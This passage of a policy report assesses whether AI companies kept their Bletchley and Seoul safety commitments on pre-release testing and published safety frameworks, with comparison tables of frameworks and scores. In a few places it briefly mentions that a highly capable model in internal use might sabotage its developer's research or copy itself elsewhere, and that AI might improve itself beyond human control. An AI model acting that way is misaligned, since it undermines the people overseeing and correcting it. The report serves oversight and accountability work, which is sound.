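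Members of Parliament treated the promise as real. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developers that had refused early access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley. The committee's full report, quoted by Computer Weekly, used the slightly more cautious phrase "the reported agreement". In the report, the committee also asked the government for a list that would have settled most of the argument: the models the institute had tested before deployment, with a summary of its findings and any changes the developers had made or refused to make as a result.

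The record improved later that year. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out in full in December. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The institutes published reports on both models within weeks of their release, but called the findings preliminary because their time was limited. These tests were finally public examples of what Sunak had described, and they involved two of the companies that Politico had criticised in the spring. However, the US institute's access came from the August agreements, not from anything the companies had said at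 Bletchley.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over testing concerns Google, the one company that had given the UK institute early access when the others had not. The main dates come from an article that TIME published in August 2025:

- 25 March 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental", with no report on its safety tests. Within days it had made the model available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.
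- 3 April. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual document on a model's testing, when the model left the experimental stage.
- 16 April. Google published an eight-page model card with only a brief section on safety tests.
- 28 April. Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.
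- 29 August. PauseAI UK, a campaign group, released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments.

In the April document, Google said it had used "third-party external testers" but did not name them. It also did not answer a press question about government testing. It did not name any of the testers until August, when a spokesperson told TIME that they included the UK institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

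The parliamentarians, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, based their case on Google's promises at Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks and to explain any part that governments played in testing them. They wanted Google to set a timetable for future safety reports and adopt a more sensible definition of deployment. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not remove Google's safety obligations. One signatory, the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback on when the brakes fail.

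Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This was probably accurate, since the institute did receive the model. But the spokesperson's statement left unclear whether the institute had tested the model before or after the launch, which was the important question.

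Google's weakest argument is that the model was "experimental". A limited trial with a few thousand volunteers might reasonably come before a full safety report, but Google had offered the model to everyone with a free account and said on social media that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". If that does not count as deployment, a company can put off its obligations indefinitely by continuing to call a model experimental.

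How serious the breach was depends on the promise. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had also told the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google did publish reports on this model, but the first, a thin document, came 22 days after release, and a fuller one came after 34 days. The reports also did not identify the outside testers. Under the Bletchley statement, the UK institute's late access is more serious than the late reports, because the participants wanted tests before deployment as well as after it, and in practice the British government had no chance to test this model before the public was using it.

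Nobody at Bletchley promised early access to every model, as Google could point out, so a finding of breach would be hard to defend on a strict reading of the text. That argument is less persuasive about how Google itself understood the arrangement, because Google attended the session and then provided early access to Gemini Ultra.

Other companies had similar lapses. TIME noted that OpenAI published a safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it in February 2025, and that xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said his group had focused on Google because it was nearby. A month later, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies while campaigners worried about Google.

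### Who tests the models now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies, compares outside testing at nine developers, six of which took part in the Bletchley session. It uses company documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

| Company | At the Bletchley session | Model | Government testers named | Other outside testers named |
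|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK | None |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-5.5 | UK and US | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Yes | Muse Spark | None | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others |
| xAI | Yes | Grok 4.1 | None | None |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Mistral Large 3 | None | None |
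| Z.ai | No | GLM-5 | None | None |
| DeepSeek | No | V4 | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None |

Of the six companies at Bletchley, only Anthropic and OpenAI named a government institute that had tested the model before release. Google and Meta had moved towards private testers, who may be just as skilled but are not the testers the governments had in mind in 2023. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing. Z.ai and the other two Chinese companies did not take part in the session, so they broke no promise made there.

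A government may have tested a model even where the government column is empty. Google introduced its list of testers with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete, and the company does appear to have changed its practice after the dispute. In a parliamentary question from January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the questioner assumed that Google had given the UK institute Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The Commons committee had asked for roughly the same information in May 2024. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The public therefore still depends largely on the companies to learn which of them cooperate.

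Where governments do get access, it can be deeper than anything the participants specified in 2023. Anthropic gave the UK institute one pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking tests and another, with its full chain of thought, for studying whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave outside testers a version of GPT-5.5 without the usual safety training and filters, so they could see what it could do. It also let the UK institute examine prototypes of its safeguards and the design of its monitoring system, which is not public.

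Outside testers still get little time with the models. OpenAI and Google told a Future of Life Institute survey that the longest continuous access either had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. That may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result, and even less for a company to fix a problem and have the testers check the fix.

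Companies also keep considerable control over what the public learns. OpenAI lets testers publish details of the pre-release period only after it has reviewed them, and it decides what goes into its system card, the testing document it publishes with a model. It added that some testers, including the government institutes in some cases, prefer to keep their full findings private. Anthropic also allows publication after a review, and Google publishes its own summary. Some government results do reach the public this way. Anthropic reported in its system card, for example, that Claude Opus 4.7 completed about five of the more than ten hours' worth of human work in the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network.

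None of the nine companies reported hiring outsiders to check whether its own dangerous-capability tests were accurate and well designed. For most of the nine, such a check may be more useful than having outsiders run new tests, since the companies' own staff do most or all of the testing.

### How far the promise was kept

The British government delivered its part well. It had said that the institute would be ready to assess models due out in 2024, and the institute was testing some of them by February of that year. The companies had no date to meet, so their delivery has to be judged model by model. Google DeepMind provided early access first, but later failed to do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI were about a year late by Sunak's account of the deal, but have since become the most reliable participants. There is little public evidence that a government has tested a leading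 model from Meta, xAI or Mistral before its release.

It is hard to judge whether the content of the promise was kept because the participants specified so little. An afternoon with a finished model would arguably have satisfied the statement, as would the much fuller access the UK institute had to GPT-5.5.

Even in the better cases, whether a company kept the promise depends on what "before deployment" means. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had made the model widely available to its own staff. Meta reported the opposite order for Muse Spark. OpenAI acknowledged that internal use becomes a risk worth considering once models are very good at hacking, because such a model might be able to sabotage the company's research or copy itself elsewhere. Tests that finish before the public launch but after staff start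 using the model come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

There is also still no agreed consequence for a bad test result. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The department relied on export-control law. The Bletchley statement gives governments no power to suspend a model, either before or after release.

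The summit probably gave the companies a reason to cooperate sooner with the UK institute, but it did not create the relationship. Sunak's speech shows that Britain already had privileged access to some models, and he had announced the institute a week before the companies met him at Bletchley. The clearest improvement, in late 2024, followed separate agreements between two companies and the American government.

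## Seoul: the promise to publish a safety framework

The Bletchley participants put so little in writing that people still argue about whether the companies promised anything there. At Seoul, in May 2024, each company signed a commitment to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By the latest counts, 12 of the 20 signatories have published one.

### What the companies signed

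In the opening paragraph of the text, archived by AGORA, the companies promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". The text then lists eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

Outcome 1 is that companies manage the risks of their models effectively. They will:

- I. assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before release, and consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate"
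- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close each model comes
- III. explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means the halt pledge
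- V. keep investing in their ability to do all of this

Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable. They will:

- VI. adhere to the first five commitments, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources that this takes

Outcome 3 is that outsiders, including governments, can see what companies are doing. They will:

- VII. be open with the public about how they implement the first six commitments, within limits, and share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments
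- VIII. explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it

Unlike the promise to publish a framework, the eight commitments have no deadlines, and some of them would be hard to break. Commitment V sets no minimum investment, and a company could satisfy Commitment VIII by stating that outsiders play no part. Commitment II is firmer, because a note at the end of the text says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies may define their thresholds by what a model can do, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people use it.

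In a separate paragraph, the companies affirm that they will follow current best practices, including red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. Much of this paragraph repeats the G7 Code.

The text does not specify whether a draft framework is enough, or make anyone responsible for checking who has published one. Both omissions became important later, and the second is why the main records of compliance come from outside organisations.

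### Who published what

The most useful record is a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR has a stake in safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), it worked with Anthropic on the first such policy in September 2023 and proposed their wider use later that month. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

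In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework and six signatories with nothing. It put IBM and Samsung in neither group. Both had published a document, but neither document fits the promise. IBM's summarises its existing AI governance without setting out a framework for severe risks. Samsung's is a safety framework for on-device AI, and models small enough to run on a phone or similar device are far from the frontier.

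The last column of the table gives the most recent date for which there is good evidence.

| Company | First framework | First published | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed in May 2024** | | | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, November 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
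| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.0, December 2025 |
| IBM | None (summary of existing practices) | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
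| Mistral AI | None | – | No framework, June 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | In place, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | Version 2, December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | None (on-device framework only) | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | No longer marked as a draft, late 2025 |
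| Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai | None | – | No framework, June 2026 |
| **Joined by February 2025** | | | |
| 01.AI | None | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | In place, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | – | No framework, late 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | In place, December 2025 |

The list has barely changed since the deadline. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks, and the December edition listed the same twelve. Several of them had revised their frameworks by then, but no signatory that missed the deadline had published one.

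There is less evidence for 2026. Zhang and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 conference paper that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept the promise, but they took that count from METR's list and did not check it again. The Future of Life Institute did check the nine companies in its index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul, and of those only Mistral and Z.ai had no framework. The other six signatories that had not published a framework appear not to have done so since METR last checked.

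Of the five companies in its index that had published frameworks, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs. It listed implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still "in progress" more than a year after the Paris summit. These labels rest largely on the companies' own survey answers, so they may reflect how strictly each company judged itself as much as how much work it had done.

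### The Midas Project's grades

METR recorded only whether a document existed. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade each of the original 16 signatories on the quality of what they had written and, where there was evidence, on what they had done. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the group announced that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

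The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something, and Mistral, which had not. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons and models that act on their own.

The tracker's author introduced the grades on the summit's opening day and asked readers not to take them too seriously, since they were one person's opinionated reading of the policies. The author invited corrections and planned to keep the tracker up to date, but was disappointed by the companies' policies. Many people had hoped that companies would compete to have the best safety policy, and the author saw little sign of urgency or rigour.

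Those caveats were lost as others used the results. The Midas Project's press release presented the grades as findings and left out the warning. One person's grades gained something close to official status later that year, when the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The report stated that only six firms had "fully met the commitments", four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

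The ITU's wording is also too generous to the best six. The tracker mainly assessed written policies, and did so within days of the deadline. The commitments cover a company's behaviour for as long as it builds frontier models, so nobody could have known by February 2025 whether a company had fully met them. A company could also apparently address every component and still earn no more than a B-, so "fully met" here means roughly that the company wrote at least a little about each component.

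The grades are most useful as a rough, early view of quality. At the end of 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published a more thorough assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and also found the commitments vague.

### What share kept the promise

By the simplest count, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) have published a framework. This count treats all signatories alike and does not account for lateness or drafts. The rate is slightly higher among the companies that signed in May 2024, at 10 of 16 (62.5%), because only two of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, have published one.

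Those four companies' names appeared on the British government's list on Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began (MLex, 2025). If they had agreed only that week, they had a few days to do what the others had nine months for, which would be a fair excuse for missing the deadline. But 01.AI and MiniMax still had not published a framework ten months later. Magic had already published its policy in 2024.

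Under stricter definitions, the result depends on the deadline and on what counts as a finished document. Of the 16 original signatories, the ten that published frameworks probably all met the deadline or came very close. The Midas Project failed six companies on 19 February, and METR likewise found no qualifying framework for six of the original signatories. Nvidia's case is less certain because its document was out by late March 2025 but may have appeared after the summit.

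An early-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* marked two of the twelve frameworks as provisional, calling xAI's a "Draft" and OpenAI's a "Beta". I count these differently in the table below, for a reason the labels don't show.

OpenAI had been using its beta framework as a working policy since 2023, so the "beta" label is a poor guide to whether the framework was in force. But a company has not yet adopted a draft, so it cannot use one to demonstrate how it has managed risks, as the Seoul companies were supposed to do.

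| What counts as keeping the promise | All 20 signatories | Original 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework, even a late one or a draft | 12 (60%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Published by the deadline, excluding xAI's draft | 11 at most (55%) | 9 (56%) |
| The same, also excluding OpenAI's beta | 10 at most (50%) | 8 (50%) |

The middle row is the fairest reading of the text, because the companies promised to publish a framework by a set date. If Nvidia was late, that row's figure for all 20 companies falls to 50%. A very lenient reader could instead accept the IBM and Samsung documents and reach 70%, but only by ignoring the words "focused on severe risks".

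All of these rates make the signatories look slightly better than they should, because they count three companies that already had frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed. Of the 13 other original signatories, seven (54%) produced a framework. Six of those seven published in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline may have prompted them.

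A simple count gives Inflection the same weight as Google. Apart from IBM, all the large American developers that signed have published a safety framework, and they build most of the models that the governments at Seoul were worried about. The gaps therefore looked fairly harmless in early 2025, but they look less so now that some of the signatories that haven't published one have much stronger models.

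### Whether the non-publishers have an excuse

A company that has fallen behind could argue that the promises don't apply to it, because they cover only frontier models and it has none. This is probably the best defence for Inflection, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, and Samsung could use it too.

Read literally, the text does seem to allow this. But some of the 16 were not leading developers when they signed, so on this reading their promises never required anything of them. Naver and G42 evidently did not read the text that way, since both published frameworks although few people would rank either among the leaders. The companies also agreed to explain changes of approach in public. A company that believed it no longer had anything to report could have said so in a paragraph on its website.

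Z.ai cannot easily claim that it has no frontier model, because it has advertised one. The company began as Zhipu AI in 2019 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, according to CAISI, the American government's testing body. CAISI has compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with frontier models from America and China. In August Z.ai presented the next version as a rival to one of Anthropic's strongest models in cyber defence.

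MiniMax is in a similar position. It reported that its M4 model could break published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and could attack the company's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A safety framework is meant to plan for abilities like these.

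The three Chinese signatories may instead feel accountable to their own government. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register many of their models and pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 national standard adds 31 categories of risk to check. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that AI might improve itself in ways that people can neither predict nor control. Chinese companies have also made safety pledges at home through a state-backed industry alliance. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai for relying on this system, and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

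The Chinese rules are legally binding, which makes them stricter in some ways than anything agreed at Seoul. But they mostly address different risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules focus mainly on harmful content and security problems, and much less on catastrophic risks. A model can pass a check on political content and discrimination even if no one has decided how much help with a biological weapon would be too much.

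Under Commitment VII of the Seoul text, a company's private disclosure to its home government supplements public disclosure and cannot replace it. The exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive details would justify leaving passages out of a framework, but it does not justify having no framework. Zhipu also knew about the 2023 rules when it signed, nine months after they took effect.

Some Chinese companies are now taking some of the precautions a framework would describe. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, and that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of M4. These precautions are sensible, but the companies announced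 them model by model. With a framework, outsiders would have known in advance what would trigger them.

The strongest evidence that Chinese rules do not prevent publication comes from DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Ma reports that around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek put a policy on its website for assessing and reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced ones. This policy is close to what Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish.

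Mistral has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers of the most powerful models draw up a "Safety and Security Framework" before putting them on the market. Mistral may now see little point in writing a second document for a voluntary promise when a regulator already expects one, but that does not explain why it missed the Paris deadline, which passed five months before the EU published the code in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the same code and still publish their frameworks. If Mistral has written a framework for the EU, it could still keep its Seoul promise, though late, by posting it online.

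## Seoul: whether the published frameworks contain what was promised

A company could meet the Paris deadline by publishing a framework that left out most of what it had promised. The signatories had agreed in some detail what their frameworks would cover, so anyone can check the twelve published frameworks against those commitments.

### Two frameworks against the Seoul text

The table below checks OpenAI's framework, which is among the most detailed, and one of the thinnest, published by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models mainly to businesses. The left column comes from AGORA's copy of the Seoul text. The details and quotations come from METR's December 2025 comparison of the frameworks and from the study by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

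| What the signatories promised | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes. "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself | No capability thresholds, though it rates harms from "Low" to "Very High" |
| Specific examples | Yes. A model that enables "novice" actors to create known biological threats | Partly. It names harms such as malware, but no point at which they become intolerable |
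| Monitoring of how close a model is | Yes. Tests of "whether a covered system has reached a capability threshold" | Weak. "Continuous monitoring", mostly for security flaws |
| Safeguards to keep risk below the thresholds | Yes, in some detail for High and much less for Critical | General measures, such as refusing harmful requests, with no link to capability levels |
| What happens at a threshold | No release until risks are "sufficiently minimized"; at Critical, "halt further development" | No conditions for halting |
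| Who is accountable | A safety group advises, leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision | The chief executive delegates authority to the chief scientist |
| What part outsiders play | Outside tests of safeguards if "high quality third-party testing is available" | "Independent third-party penetration testing" |

OpenAI's framework contains something for every row of the table. OpenAI does less well on a further promise, to explain how it chose its thresholds. It gives criteria for deciding which risks to track: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. But the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined the thresholds themselves. The signatories did not qualify this promise with "as appropriate", so the missing explanation counts as an omission,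 though a small one compared with Cohere's.

Cohere's lack of thresholds and halting conditions is much more serious. The signatories could base thresholds on estimates of risk instead of capabilities, and Cohere does rate the likelihood and severity of various harms, but it doesn't say which ratings would be too high. It also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, saying that research on these lacks "methodological maturity". It concentrates on malware, insecure code, illegal discrimination and the sexual exploitation of children, which are serious harms but mostly not the large-scale dangers that the companies at Seoul had in mind. On a plain reading, Cohere published a framework but did not keep its promise about what the framework would contain.

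### What the twelve have in common

Most of the other frameworks are closer to OpenAI's. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve cover safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine say when or how often the company will run tests. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities, so that a poor test does not make a dangerous model look safe.

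Adding these up, the companies included 89 of a possible 108 elements (82%). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine.

The thresholds are also similar. Eleven of the twelve companies name biological or chemical weapons as a risk, and several are concerned about misuse by people with limited technical training. OpenAI describes a novice with a basic technical background, Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example, and G42 describes someone with "only introductory biology experience". This agreement among competitors gives governments something to compare, but it did not all come from Seoul. Anthropic credits its own 2023 policy, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

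Only nine of the 20 signatories (45%) have published frameworks with capability thresholds. Eight published nothing that qualifies as a framework, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds. Nvidia can reasonably argue that the Seoul text allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, and that its framework scores risks by their likelihood, severity and observability.

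METR recorded only whether an element was present, which is a low bar. For example, it credited xAI with covering the security of its model weights. But Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures, because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues asked how much each company had committed to, and how firmly. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas:

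- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable
- treating them with safeguards and security
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

The four areas count equally, and the twelve frameworks received 780 separate scores in total. A company received 0% for a practice it did not mention, 25% for partial coverage, and 75% for substantial detail. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher made the first assessment of three areas and another assessed the fourth, governance. Two more then checked that all the companies had been treated alike. The researchers published their reasons for every score, over 100,000 words in total, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

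| Company | Elements found by METR (of 9) | SaferAI overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
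| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | – | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | – | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that matches the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclosed.

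The companies did particularly badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI's ideal tolerance combines the size of a harm with its probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies has written one. For OpenAI, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

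A capability threshold is enough to satisfy the text of the Seoul commitments, which don't require companies to state a probability. But unless a company also states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is sensible. The companies also agreed to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", but almost all of them scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind attributes its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" but gives no details.

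Companies also scored poorly on searching for unknown risks. Nine scored 0% and the others no more than 10%, because their frameworks deal with dangers they have already listed. The beta version of OpenAI's framework had a workstream for adding new categories of risk, but the current version does not. The Seoul text does not require a framework to describe such a search, although the signatories separately affirmed that they would have testers look for "severe and novel threats".

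Few companies have adopted the existing practices for independent oversight. Only Anthropic has a clear equivalent of a chief risk officer, and only G42 has a dedicated risk committee at management level. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedures without checking whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's safety advisory group scored well, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

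Governance also has the largest gap between the median (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow audits and risk committees from older industries, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring some AI risks. If so, companies have less excuse for weak governance than for weak measurement. A lack of good methods might also excuse weak measures against loss of control, where the median was 6%.

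### What a low score means

Stelling and colleagues scored companies against what they call an aspirational benchmark, with criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management. The Seoul signatories promised less, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. For example, the signatories said they would assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", which a company can do without a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. OpenAI scored 33% but can point to something for every item on the Seoul checklist.

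The scores also do not measure what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. As in the White House study, a company gets no credit for good safeguards it does not disclose. Nor do the scores measure whether thresholds are set at the right level, so a company would get credit for a clearly defined threshold even if it were so high that a model reaching it would already be dangerous.

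The scores also contain some noise. SaferAI released an earlier edition in July 2025, also with 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, all within two points of their scores in the later study. The scores within each area were less stable. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which has July scores on the same numbered criteria, puts Meta at 33% for identifying risks, against 23% in the later study. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their frameworks during their work, so Meta's drop probably came from re-marking, and its one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little.

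The Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks as part of its wider index. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. It rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI rated Meta higher. Z.ai, which has no framework, received a D-, one step below xAI.

### Revisions that made the wording weaker

Some of Google DeepMind's and xAI's scores fell because the companies had changed the text of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) scored Google DeepMind at 16% and xAI at 23% in July 2025. The later study scored them at 12% and 16%.

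Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework in September, called it the company's most comprehensive approach yet. In one respect they were right, because no other framework covered all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. But several passages had become vaguer. Version 2 had a threshold for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3 uses "historical rates" as the comparison and gives no figure. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

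xAI made larger changes. In its February 2025 draft it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version it "may notify" law enforcement, and the promise of outside testing is gone. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which it had released in July, had already exceeded them on hacking tests.

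The signatories could revise their approaches, but they had promised to explain changes in public, "including their reasons". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either Google DeepMind or xAI. This may be easier to establish as a breach than most of the gaps in the frameworks, because the duty to explain is unqualified. The companies could reply that they had edited a document, not changed their approach, which is plausible for some of Google DeepMind's changes but much less so for xAI's deleted thresholds. Anthropic did give its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, in a version that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates to 24 February 2026. SaferAI's 34% score applies to the previous version.

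### Why a breach is hard to establish

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight Seoul commitments, qualifying the duties to assess risks before and during training, to consider test results, to involve home governments in setting thresholds, and to share confidential details with trusted bodies. A company that never asked its government about its thresholds can therefore answer that asking was not appropriate in its case. To prove a breach, a campaigner would have to show that this judgement was unreasonable, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

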